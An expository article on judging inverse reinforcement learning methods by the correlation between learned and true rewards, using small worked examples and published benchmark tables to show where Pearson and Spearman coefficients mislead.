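# Judging learned reward functions by their correlation with the true reward

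## What a learned reward is compared with, and why correlation is used

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL methods start from the behaviour of an agent that presumably does its task well and work back to a reward function that would explain it. This is useful because some tasks are easy to show but hard to specify. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

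Researchers usually test an IRL algorithm on a task where they already know the reward. They write a reward function (the true reward), train an agent to do well under it, record the agent's behavior, and give the algorithm only these recordings, called demonstrations. The algorithm returns a learned reward, and the researchers measure how close it is to the true reward.

Many papers compare a learned reward with the true reward by computing a correlation coefficient. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (2017) found that the coefficient rose as the algorithm was given more of an agent's moves in a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reported both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score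 Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reported both, for nine algorithms on six simulated tasks. The reasons for using correlation are easiest to see in a task small enough to work out by hand.

### A robot with two docks

A robot stands in a hall and needs to recharge. It can wait, enter a corridor that leads to the main dock, or climb a ramp that leads to a spare dock. It cannot turn back, and the episode ends when it reaches either dock. Each place is a *state* and each choice is an *action*. A *transition* is one step, which consists of a state, an action, and the state that follows. This task has five transitions. The table gives the true reward for each and a reward that an IRL algorithm might have returned.

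| Transition | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait in the hall | 0 | 1 |
| Hall to corridor | −1 | 2 |
| Corridor to main dock | 10 | 7 |
| Hall to ramp | −2 | 0 |
| Ramp to spare dock | 3 | 5 |

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards it collects over an episode, with each reward multiplied by a *discount* factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, going to the main dock returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, going to the spare dock returns −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7, and waiting forever returns 0. The best policy under the true reward is to go to the main dock. *Regret* is the true return the robot loses if it follows the best policy for the learned reward instead. If that policy goes to the spare dock, the regret is 8 − 0.7 = 7.3.

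### Why demonstrations do not settle the reward

Suppose every demonstration shows the robot going straight to the main dock. The true reward explains this, but so does a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy then returns 0 and the demonstrated one is as good as any. Many rewards make the observed policy optimal, a problem that Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proposed choosing, among these rewards, the one that best separates the observed policy from worse ones.

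An algorithm that assumes a noisier demonstrator rules out the all-zero reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) describes two common assumptions of this kind. A Boltzmann-rational agent gives every action some probability, which grows exponentially with the action's value. A maximum-causal-entropy agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting randomly. Under a zero reward, the Boltzmann-rational robot would pick its three moves from the hall equally often. The maximum-causal-entropy robot would favour waiting, which keeps all three choices open, and would take the corridor no more often than the ramp. Demonstrations that always go straight to the main dock fit neither prediction. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point against the common claim that a constant reward can explain any behaviour.

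Other ambiguities are harder to get rid of. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number and leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping also preserves the optimal policies. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. If Φ is 5 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere, entering the corridor now gives a reward of −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and moving on to the main dock gives 10 − 5 = 5. Both rewards have changed, but the route's return is still 3.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 8. The amount shaping adds when the agent enters a state is cancelled when it leaves, so over a whole episode only the potential of the starting state remains, and the choice of route can't affect that. Ng and colleagues also showed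 that shaping is the only addition guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment.

Shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount. This preserves the differences between those values, so even a noisy demonstrator's choices cannot resolve the ambiguity of shaping. More recordings of the same agent in the same task don't help either, because two rewards that produce identical behaviour also produce identical data.

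An IRL algorithm must therefore pick one candidate by some rule of its own. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, for example, first learns how the value of an action changes as the action varies, which leaves an unknown offset in each state. It then chooses the offsets mainly to keep the implied rewards small, with the value set to zero wherever an episode has ended. The demonstrations do not determine this preference for small rewards, and another algorithm could reasonably use a different rule. Some of the gap between a learned and a true reward may come only from the choice of rule.

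### From numerical error to correlation

The obvious measure of how far apart two rewards are, the square root of their mean squared difference, works badly on the robot's task. Doubling the true reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, yet the doubled reward has an error of 4.8 over the five transitions. The learned reward in the table has an error of only 2.3, even though a robot that optimised it would never leave the hall, as shown later. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the error can also be small between rewards that rank policies very differently. For example, a hundredth of the true reward and the negative of that reward rank all policies in opposite orders, but the error between them is less than 0.1.

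A correlation coefficient throws the scale away. For n pairs of true rewards xᵢ and learned rewards yᵢ, with means x̄ and ȳ, Pearson's coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

and lies between −1 and 1. In the table the true rewards have a mean of 2 and the learned rewards a mean of 3. In the order of the rows, the true rewards differ from their mean by −2, −3, 8, −4 and 1, and the learned ones by −2, −1, 4, −3 and 2. The products of these deviations add up to 53. The squares add up to 94 and 34, so r = 53/√(94 × 34) ≈ 0.94.

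Spearman's coefficient, ρ, is Pearson's r computed on ranks instead of values. When no two values tie, it reduces to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. Counting up from the lowest reward, the true ranks are 3, 2, 5, 1 and 4, and the learned ranks are 2, 3, 5, 1 and 4. Waiting and entering the corridor have changed places and nothing else has moved. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020), which used both coefficients to compare an IRL method with a baseline, describes Pearson's as a measure of linear correlation and Spearman's as the strength and direction of a monotonic relationship.

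Pearson's r stays the same when either reward is multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. A learned reward that is double the true reward therefore has r = 1 with it, and one that is the true reward with its sign reversed has r = −1. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) justifies using Pearson's r on the grounds that scaling and shifting a reward in these ways do not alter its effect. Spearman's ρ disregards much more, because it stays the same under any transformation that keeps the values in order. For example, cubing every true reward leaves ρ between the original and cubed values at 1, but r drops to 0.93.

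*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding a constant to the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in discounted tasks that never end, a condition that papers do not always state. The robot's task ends at a dock. Under the learned reward in the table, waiting gives 1 at every step, which adds up to a discounted return of 10 over an endless wait, while the main dock returns only 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3. The best policy for that reward is to stay in the hall, at a regret of 8. If 1 is subtracted from all five learned rewards, waiting returns 0, the main dock returns 6.4, and the regret is zero. Both versions have r = 0.94 and ρ = 0.9. When the agent can affect when the episode ends, the constant that Pearson correlation ignores may therefore determine what the agent does.

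Shaping causes the opposite problem. The shaped reward with 3.5 and 5 in the corridor doesn't change behaviour, but its correlation with the true reward is only r = 0.74. A careful comparison therefore corrects for shaping before computing the correlation.

### Training a policy on the learned reward

Before researchers turned to correlation, they judged a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring that policy under the true reward. The gap between that score and the best policy's score is the regret. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it to Ng and Russell's paper. It suits anyone whose aim is good behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) conceded that their algorithm might never recover the expert's reward, but claimed success because its policy performed almost as well as the expert under that reward.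 According to Skalse, inferring the demonstrator's own preferences matters little for imitation but is the whole purpose when someone is trying to learn what an agent wants.

The first drawback of the rollout method is that it requires a training run for every reward under test. This can be prohibitive when tracking how a reward changes over time. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* followed two algorithms through training and found that the correlation with the true rewards started high but dropped sharply for MA-GAIL, while it stayed high for the paper's own method. The rollout method would have required training a new policy at each checkpoint to show this.

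A bad score is also hard to interpret, because the reward may be wrong or the optimiser may have failed on a good one. For example, if the robot has the true reward but a crude learner that looks only one step ahead, it compares 0 for waiting with −1 for the corridor and stays in the hall. Its regret is 8 even though the reward is correct. Skalse and colleagues also object that the method makes it difficult to separate problems in policy optimisation from problems in reward learning.

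A good score is evidence only about the environment in which the policy ran. Gleave and colleagues give a three-state example. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but the algorithm learns a reward that ranks A above C and C above B. As long as A is reachable, the agent goes there and the test reveals no error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. Comparing the rewards directly can reveal that B and C are swapped without making A unreachable, provided the samples include B and C.

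Correlation can be computed without a training run or an optimiser, even on transitions that the demonstrator never made. But unlike regret, it does not measure behaviour, as the example of the robot in the hall shows, so recent papers tend to report both. Chen and colleagues trained fresh policies on the learned rewards in three mazes and a simulated kitchen. For two higher-dimensional manipulation tasks, they instead tested whether each reward separated good trajectories from bad ones. Correlation is the only measure of reward quality in their study that covers all six tasks, and their method averaged a Pearson correlation of 0.77 and a Spearman correlation of 0.85 across them.

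In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested reconstructed rewards both by correlation and by training on them. They used five reward models, which are networks that score a language model's responses and serve as the reward when developers fine-tune it. They reconstructed each reward from the language model's responses before and after fine-tuning. Pearson correlations with the original rewards ranged from 0.86 to 0.91, and Spearman correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. They warned that a reward can match on average and still differ in the regions that matter most for training, so they also trained a new policy on each reconstruction and measured how much of the original reward it lost. The five reconstructions rank in the same order on both tests, with a loss of 0.06 for the one with the highest Pearson correlation and 0.26 for the one with the lowest. This is encouraging for correlation,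 but there were only five cases, all using one training procedure and one method of reconstruction.

### Where a true reward exists

Judging a learned reward by its correlation with the true reward requires knowing the true reward. It is known in simulated benchmarks because someone programmed it so that agents could learn the task. It is also known in gridworld experiments with synthetic demonstrators, because the experimenter chooses the demonstrators' reward.

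Beigi and colleagues treated an existing reward model as ground truth. This is legitimate for their purpose, since they were testing whether their method could recover the signal that had shaped the language model. A correlation of 0.9 with that signal does not show whether the signal matched what people prefer. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators do something similar by training one proxy reward on a large body of human data, then using it to judge algorithms that learned from less data.

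For people and animals, there is no recorded true reward to compare with a learned one. Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of IRL, describe learning how drivers weigh safety against speed from recordings of cars merging onto a freeway. The recordings contain positions and speeds, but not what the drivers cared about. Skalse mentions the use of IRL to understand animal behaviour, where the true reward is also unrecorded. He also notes that human data differ observably from data synthesised under the standard assumptions, so an algorithm with an excellent correlation on synthetic demonstrators has been tested under conditions that real demonstrators do not meet.

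When no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues propose comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the larger clusters, because several methods have arrived at similar results. This agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a mistaken assumption about how the demonstrator chooses, since they could then agree closely and all be wrong.

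## Choosing what to correlate: single steps, whole episodes or rankings

To compare a learned reward with the true one, an evaluator:

1. freezes the learned reward, so that further training cannot change it;
2. draws a set of transitions;
3. scores every transition under both rewards;
4. computes the correlation between the two lists of scores.

The robot example used this procedure on all five transitions in the table. In a larger task, nobody can list every transition, so the evaluator uses a sample.

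Freezing is easy when the algorithm returns the reward as a separate network, as the method of Chen and colleagues does. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, introduced an algorithm without one. It learns a Q-function, which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state. The evaluator then works out the reward from it:

r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

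Here V(s′) is the value of the next state under the learned policy, so the evaluator has to freeze the policy along with the Q-function. The formula also depends on the next state. If the true reward depends only on the state and action, and an action can lead to several next states, the evaluator has to average the learned reward over those states for a fair comparison. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (Li, Huang and Su, 2025) uses the same formula but takes the next state from a learned model of the environment, so errors in that model can also affect the correlation.

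A correlation can use scores for single steps, their sums over episodes, the sequence of scores within an episode, or a ranking of trajectories or policies. Published correlations for IQ-Learn vary widely. Garg and colleagues reported 0.99 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using totals over whole episodes. Chen and colleagues got an average of 0.53 over six tasks, using individual samples. Li and colleagues got 0.49 on Hopper Hop, a similar robot from another benchmark. The tasks and implementations also differ, which may explain much of the gap.

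### Reward per step

The most direct choice is to correlate the rewards of single steps. In 2026, Chen and colleagues scored the same state-action samples under the learned and the true reward and averaged over five runs. Each cell below gives Pearson's r, then Spearman's ρ, and the methods are listed from highest to lowest average r. The first three tasks are mazes. In Push-T the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Pen a simulated hand manipulates a pen. LFIRL is Chen and colleagues' method.

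| Task | LFIRL | ML-IRL | DIFO | AIRL | ValueDICE | DRAIL | CLARE | IQ-Learn | Offline ML-IRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U-shaped maze | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.79 | 0.65 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.52 |
| Medium maze | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.61 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.47 / 0.58 |
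| Large maze | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.68 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.69 / 0.78 | 0.49 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.42 / 0.62 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.77 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.54 |
| Push-T | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.69 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.79 | 0.48 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
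| Pen | 0.79 / 0.85 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.43 |
| Average | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.47 / 0.54 |

AIRL dates from 2018 and still averages more than several later methods, including IQ-Learn.

Correlating single steps gives the evaluator plenty of data, and the length of an episode doesn't affect each score. But it doesn't show how errors add up along a route. In the table, LFIRL has r = 0.83 in the U-shaped maze and 0.84 in the large one. When Chen and colleagues trained policies on the learned rewards at their default settings, the policies succeeded in 98% of attempts in the U-shaped maze and 31% in the large one. The reward may not be the cause, since a large maze is harder for any learner, but the step correlations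 didn't reflect the difference.

Li and colleagues compared their method with IQ-Learn on four simulated running and hopping tasks. The Pearson correlation was 0.88 for their method and 0.49 for IQ-Learn on Hopper Hop, 0.87 and 0.79 on Cheetah Run, 0.91 and 0.65 on Walker Run, and 0.93 and 0.88 on Quadruped Run. They appear to have correlated rewards for single steps, because their formula gives a reward for each state and action, but they don't say so outright. In a plot of five trajectories from the trained agent on Cheetah Run, the learned rewards scatter most widely where the true reward is high. They suggest this is because many reward functions make the same trajectories optimal, and their training objective favours one that spreads reward more evenly over expert behaviour.

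### Return per episode

An evaluator can also add up the rewards within each episode to get a true return and a learned return, then correlate the two across a set of episodes. The sample size for this *episode return correlation* is the number of episodes, however many steps they contain.

Garg and colleagues found that on Hopper, the episode rewards IQ-Learn produced after learning from 10 demonstrations had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Two older methods, GAIL and SQIL, reached 0.90 and 0.72. GAIL trains the learner against a classifier trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, while SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to the demonstrator's moves and 0 to the learner's. Garg and colleagues concluded that IQ-Learn's rewards were almost linear in the true ones and therefore suitable for IRL.

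A high episode return correlation supports that conclusion only if the episodes have similar lengths, because a longer episode has more rewards to add up. The table shows four episodes of 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, with their undiscounted true returns and their returns under two bad learned rewards. One learned reward gives 1 at every step. The other, the "backwards" reward, averages 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2 per step in the four episodes.

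| Steps | True return | True reward per step | Return, constant reward | Return, backwards reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 50 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 110 |
| 200 | 220 | 1.1 | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 360 | 0.9 | 400 | 480 |

The constant reward gives every step the same score, yet its episode returns have a correlation of 0.993 with the true returns. Spearman's ρ is even more misleading here, because the constant reward puts the four returns in the right order and so gets ρ = 1. The backwards reward ranks the episodes in reverse order of reward per step, but its returns still correlate with the true ones at 0.98.

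Benchmarks that reward an agent for staying upright can have this problem. In the standard version of Hopper, the robot gets 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The episode ends when it falls or after 1,000 steps. An expert that lasts all 1,000 steps gets 1,000 of its roughly 3,500 points for staying upright, and it had to stay upright to get the rest.

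How far this explains the 0.99 depends on which episodes were used to compute it. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, a random policy averaged 14 points on Hopper and the demonstrator 3,533. If the episodes covered that whole range, a constant reward would probably have correlated very well too. IQ-Learn's own policy averaged 3,529 with a standard deviation of only 15, which suggests that its episodes had nearly equal lengths. A correlation of 0.99 among those episodes alone would be strong evidence that the learned reward tracks fine differences in how the robot hops. The lower correlations for GAIL and SQIL don't show which episodes were used, since a poor learned reward can easily do worse than a constant.

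CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, is the extreme case. Its standard version gives 1 point for every step until the pole falls, so the true reward is constant during the episode. A correlation between single steps is therefore undefined, because the formula divides by the variation in the true reward, which is zero. Garg and colleagues report 0.99 for CartPole, which is presumably a correlation of returns, and a constant positive reward would score exactly 1 on that measure. They also report 0.92 for LunarLander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for the video game Pong. In the standard Half-Cheetah every episode runs for the same number of steps, and in Pong a longer game is not necessarily a better one, so a constant reward would gain little or nothing in either. The pattern fits the worry that episode length inflates the correlation, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to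 prove it.

The simplest remedy is to cut the episodes into segments of equal length and correlate the segment returns. Under the constant reward, every 50-step segment then returns 50, so the correlation is undefined. Dividing each return by its number of steps also helps. In the example, this changes the backwards reward's correlation from 0.98 to −1. An evaluator who needs whole episodes can report the correlation for a constant reward as a baseline. In the example, that baseline is 0.993, which is higher than the backwards reward's 0.98.

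However, the correlation between returns of equal segments is unaffected by a constant added to the reward at every step, because the constant shifts every segment's return by the same amount. This is a problem in tasks where the constant determines whether the agent tries to end the episode. The correlation between returns of whole episodes does change. If the learned reward is the true reward minus 2 at every step, its step correlation is exactly 1, but the four episode returns become −40, −100, −180 and −440, and their correlation with the true returns is −0.98. An agent trained on this reward would have reason to end episodes early. Where the agent can end the episode, it makes sense to report correlations for both equal segments and whole episodes.

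### Steps that disagree and returns that agree

A learned reward can also correlate weakly with the true reward at single steps but strongly over whole episodes. Suppose the true reward is constant within an episode and varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise at every step, with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between single steps is then 1/√(1 + 3²) ≈ 0.32. Over 100 steps, the standard deviation of the true return grows a hundredfold, to 100, while that of the summed noise grows only tenfold, to 30, because the noise partly cancels. The correlation between returns is therefore 100/√(100² + 30²) ≈ 0.96.

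This improvement depends on the true reward staying high throughout good episodes. If it varied independently from step to step, the spread of its sum would also be only ten times that of a single step, and the returns would correlate at 0.32, just as the steps do.

Timing errors have a similar effect, even without noise. If the true rewards over four steps are 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the learned rewards are the same but one step late, at 0, 0, 10 and 0, the totals are equal but the step correlation is −0.33. Potential shaping can also lower the step correlation. The shaped reward for the robot's corridor had a step correlation of only 0.74 with the true reward, although the discounted return of every route from the hall was unchanged.

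Agreement between the totals may be enough for someone who only wants to score finished episodes, but training a policy requires more than that. A frozen reward makes the same error every time the agent returns to a state, so the errors are not independent noise. An agent that finds a state with an error in its favour can stay there and collect the extra reward repeatedly. Errors that cancelled out over the sampled episodes would then add up.

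### Reward over time within an episode

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared how the true and learned rewards rise and fall over an episode. Its method, RAPL, uses a simulated user's rankings of videos to learn which visual features matter to that user, then rewards a robot for behaving as in a video the user prefers. To compute the reward, RAPL matches the frames of the robot's video to those of the preferred one so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. The score of one frame therefore depends on the rest of the video, so an evaluator cannot draw frames at random and score them separately.

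Tian and colleagues computed Spearman's ρ between the two reward sequences and averaged it across 100 videos. RAPL scored 0.59 on a task in which a robot arm pushes objects together into a goal region, 0.47 when the reward transferred to a different arm, and 0.61 on a table with distracting objects. A reward model trained directly on preferences scored 0.38, 0.31 and 0.26. Four rewards built on pre-trained image models ranged from −0.17 to 0.19.

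RAPL's average of 0.59 can't be compared directly with the 0.99 for Hopper, because one coefficient is for reward over time and the other is for returns. The higher one is not necessarily the better result. Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time on the first task, comparable to policies trained on the true reward. Policies trained on the competing rewards, including the one with a correlation of 0.38, generally succeeded no more than about 10% of the time.

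Averaging the correlations within episodes also discards every comparison between episodes. Suppose the true rewards are 11, 12 and 13 in a good episode and 1, 2 and 3 in a bad one, but the learned reward gives 1, 2 and 3 to the good episode and 11, 12 and 13 to the bad one. The correlation within each episode is 1, so the average is also 1, but pooling all six steps gives r = −0.95. Something similar happened in a simpler task that Tian and colleagues studied, where the user wanted the robot to keep out of a forbidden zone. A competing reward, based on how much the current image resembled the goal, stayed high in a video where the robot made progress by entering the zone.

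This kind of correlation can be inflated if both rewards simply rise over time. If the true reward rises steadily as the robot nears its goal, a learned reward that only counts the steps so far gets ρ = 1. A step counter is therefore the natural baseline here, as a constant reward is for returns.

### Rankings of trajectories and policies

Some evaluators check only whether the learned reward ranks behaviour correctly. Chen and colleagues ran a coarse version of this test on Push-T and Pen, using the learned reward to classify trajectories as good or bad. There were equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. On Push-T, the reward from Offline ML-IRL classified only 43% correctly, even though its step rewards had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 and a Spearman correlation of 0.53 with the true ones.

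Ranking policies comes closer to how people use a reward, since an optimiser searches for the policy with the highest return. The robot in the hall has three simple policies:

| Policy | True return | Learned return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the main dock | 8 | 8.3 |
| Go to the spare dock | 0.7 | 4.5 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 10 |

The learned reward ranks waiting first among the three policies, while the true reward ranks it last. Spearman's ρ falls from 0.9 over the five transitions to −0.5 over the three policies' returns, and Pearson's r falls from 0.94 to 0.14.

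The result depends heavily on which policies the evaluator includes. Without the waiting policy, both rewards rank the main dock above the spare dock, and ρ = 1. Policies saved at different stages of an ordinary training run are convenient because they already exist and range from poor to good. But they all come from an agent trained on the true reward, so they may include nothing like waiting in the hall forever.

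Even with a large and varied collection of policies, Spearman's ρ can be high when the learned reward ranks a bad policy first, because ρ counts a mistake at the top of the ranking the same as one in the middle. If a learned reward ranks 100 policies correctly except that it moves the worst one to first place, one policy is out by 99 places and the other 99 by one place each. The squared differences add up to 99² + 99 = 9,900, so ρ = 1 − 59,400/999,900 ≈ 0.94. Yet an optimiser choosing among these policies by the learned reward would pick the worst one. A paper that ranks policies should therefore also report the true return of the policy that the learned reward puts first, and compare it with that of the best policy in the collection.

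The evaluator also needs enough episodes from each policy to estimate its return. With too few, two policies of similar quality may swap places in the ranking by chance, which lowers the correlation even if the learned reward is perfect.

### What a paper has to state

To interpret a correlation coefficient, a reader needs to know what the paper correlated, how many of those items there were and where they came from. Published papers differ in how much of this they report. Tian and colleagues give the unit, the number of videos and how they averaged. Chen and colleagues make clear that they evaluated both rewards on the same state-action samples, but not how they collected the samples. Garg and colleagues specify that they used episode rewards for their Hopper comparison, but in their table for all five tasks they write only "reward correlation".

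For returns, the paper also has to report the range of episode lengths, what ends an episode, and whether it discounted the rewards or divided them by length. Next to the main result, it should give the coefficient of a constant reward on the same episodes. For reward over time, it has to report whether it averaged the coefficient over episodes or pooled the steps, and how well a step counter would have done. For a ranking, it should describe the policies and give the number of episodes run for each.

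A paper can report all of this in a few sentences. For Hopper, with invented figures, it could write: "We cut 40 episodes, of 50 to 1,000 steps each, into 400 segments of 50 steps. Pearson's r between the true and learned undiscounted returns of the segments was 0.71. For whole episodes it was 0.97, compared with 0.96 for a constant reward." A reader who saw only the 0.97 would think the learned reward was much better than the other two figures suggest.

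## Choosing the coefficient: what Pearson and Spearman each fail to show

An agent trained on a learned reward can do the wrong thing even when that reward has a Spearman or Pearson correlation of 1 with the true reward. A few small examples show how.

### The right order and the wrong path

An agent has to choose between two paths of three steps each. There is no discounting.

| Path | True rewards | True return | Learned rewards | Learned return |
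| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Early | 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 9, 0, 0 | 9 |

The learned reward differs from the true one at a single step, where it gives 9 instead of 5. The six steps stay in the same order, so Spearman's ρ is 1, and Pearson's r is 0.965. But the steady path has a higher total reward than the early path under the true reward (6 to 5) and a lower one under the learned reward (6 to 9).

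Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the rewards, but an agent that plans adds rewards together, so their sizes matter too. For example, a path with three rewards of 2 is better than a path with a single reward of 5. If the learned reward function replaces the 5 with any value above 2 and leaves the 2s unchanged, ρ stays at 1, but a value above 6 makes the agent choose the worse path.

Pearson's r does use the sizes of the rewards, but it isn't a reliable warning either. If the learned reward gives 6.1 instead of 5, the agent still picks the wrong path, yet r is 0.994. If it gives 3, the agent picks the right path, but r is only 0.93. This can happen because r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while the agent's choice depends on whether an error changes which path has the higher total.

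*LEMUR* (2026), which learns rewards from the preferences of simulated teachers, reports both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients. It calls Pearson's stricter because it penalises any nonlinear distortion, and warns that correlation over single states can be high even when the learned reward ranks whole behaviours wrongly.

The same problem arises when an agent adds up rewards for different goals. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between a city route and a highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency double weight gets totals of −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, and takes the highway. Suppose a learned efficiency reward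 gave the highway −2.5 instead of −2.1. The routes would still rank in the same order on each goal, but the highway's total would drop to −6.2 and the driver would switch to the city route. To preserve the sizes of the differences, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues trained their rewards on comparisons that recorded how much better one trajectory was than another.

### Ranking returns when outcomes are uncertain

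Correlating whole returns exposes the error in the path example because the learned reward reverses the order of the two returns. It doesn't help if the outcome of a choice depends on chance and the evaluator ranks only the outcomes.

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed return of 5 or a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 9. The gamble is worth 4.5 on average, so the guaranteed return is better. If a learned reward turns the 9 into 12, the gamble's average rises to 6 and the agent takes it. Spearman's ρ over the three possible returns is still 1 because their order hasn't changed, and Pearson's r is 0.987.

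An average is a sum weighted by probabilities, so it too depends on sizes. A perfect Pearson correlation would be enough here. If the learned return of every possible trajectory is a positive multiple of its true return plus a constant, the same relation holds between their averages, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation between average returns as a sufficient condition for two rewards to rank all gambles alike.

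Their own measure, described below, can rank the prospects themselves. Suppose a car that drives safely earns a return of 10, a parked car earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Driving with a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it is better than staying parked. If a learned reward gave the crash −100, the same drive would be worth −1 and staying parked would be better. Both rewards rank the three outcomes in the same order, so ρ over those outcomes is still 1. If the evaluator adds the risky drive as a fourth item, it swaps places with parking and ρ falls to 0.8. In practice, an evaluator can include such risks by correlating the average returns of policies.

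### A perfect Pearson correlation and an agent that never finishes

As the robot in the hall showed, a constant that Pearson's r ignores can matter when the agent decides whether an episode ends.

Suppose the true reward is −1 for every ordinary step and 10 for the step that reaches the goal. The learned reward adds 2 to both, giving 1 and 12. The correlation between the two rewards is exactly 1 over any sample that includes both kinds of step. With a discount factor of 0.99, reaching the goal on the fifth step gives a learned return of about 15.5, while walking forever gives 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An agent that maximizes the learned return therefore never finishes, and its true return is −100, compared with about 5.7 for reaching the goal on the fifth step.

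An evaluator can fix this by including steps from after the episode ends. Chen and colleagues define their tasks so that a finished episode leads to an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where every action has a reward of 0. The evaluator can add these steps to the sample and enter 0 for both rewards. The learned reward has to be 0 there, whatever the network would output, because an agent receives no reward once its episode is over. An ordinary step has a true reward below these zeros but a learned reward above them.

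The table shows the effect for a sample of four ordinary steps and one goal step.

| Zero-reward steps added | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.96 | −0.33 |
| Number grows without limit | 0.94 | −0.60 |

Pearson's r barely changes, because the goal's large reward dominates it. Spearman's ρ drops sharply, so it is the better coefficient for this check. Harmless shifts also don't lower it. If the learned reward adds 0.5 instead of 2, an ordinary step still has a negative reward, the agent still finishes, and ρ stays at 1 however many zeros the evaluator adds. Both coefficients depend on the number of zeros, so a paper should report that number and also give the result without the zeros.

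### When the two coefficients disagree

In Chen and colleagues' results table, Spearman's ρ is higher than Pearson's r in 45 of the 54 pairs. The choice of coefficient sometimes decides which method looks better. In the U-shaped maze, ML-IRL has a higher r than AIRL (0.78 vs. 0.65) but a lower ρ (0.75 vs. 0.86). On Push-T, DIFO has the higher r and LFIRL has the higher ρ. A gap between the coefficients usually comes from outliers, ties or a curved relation.

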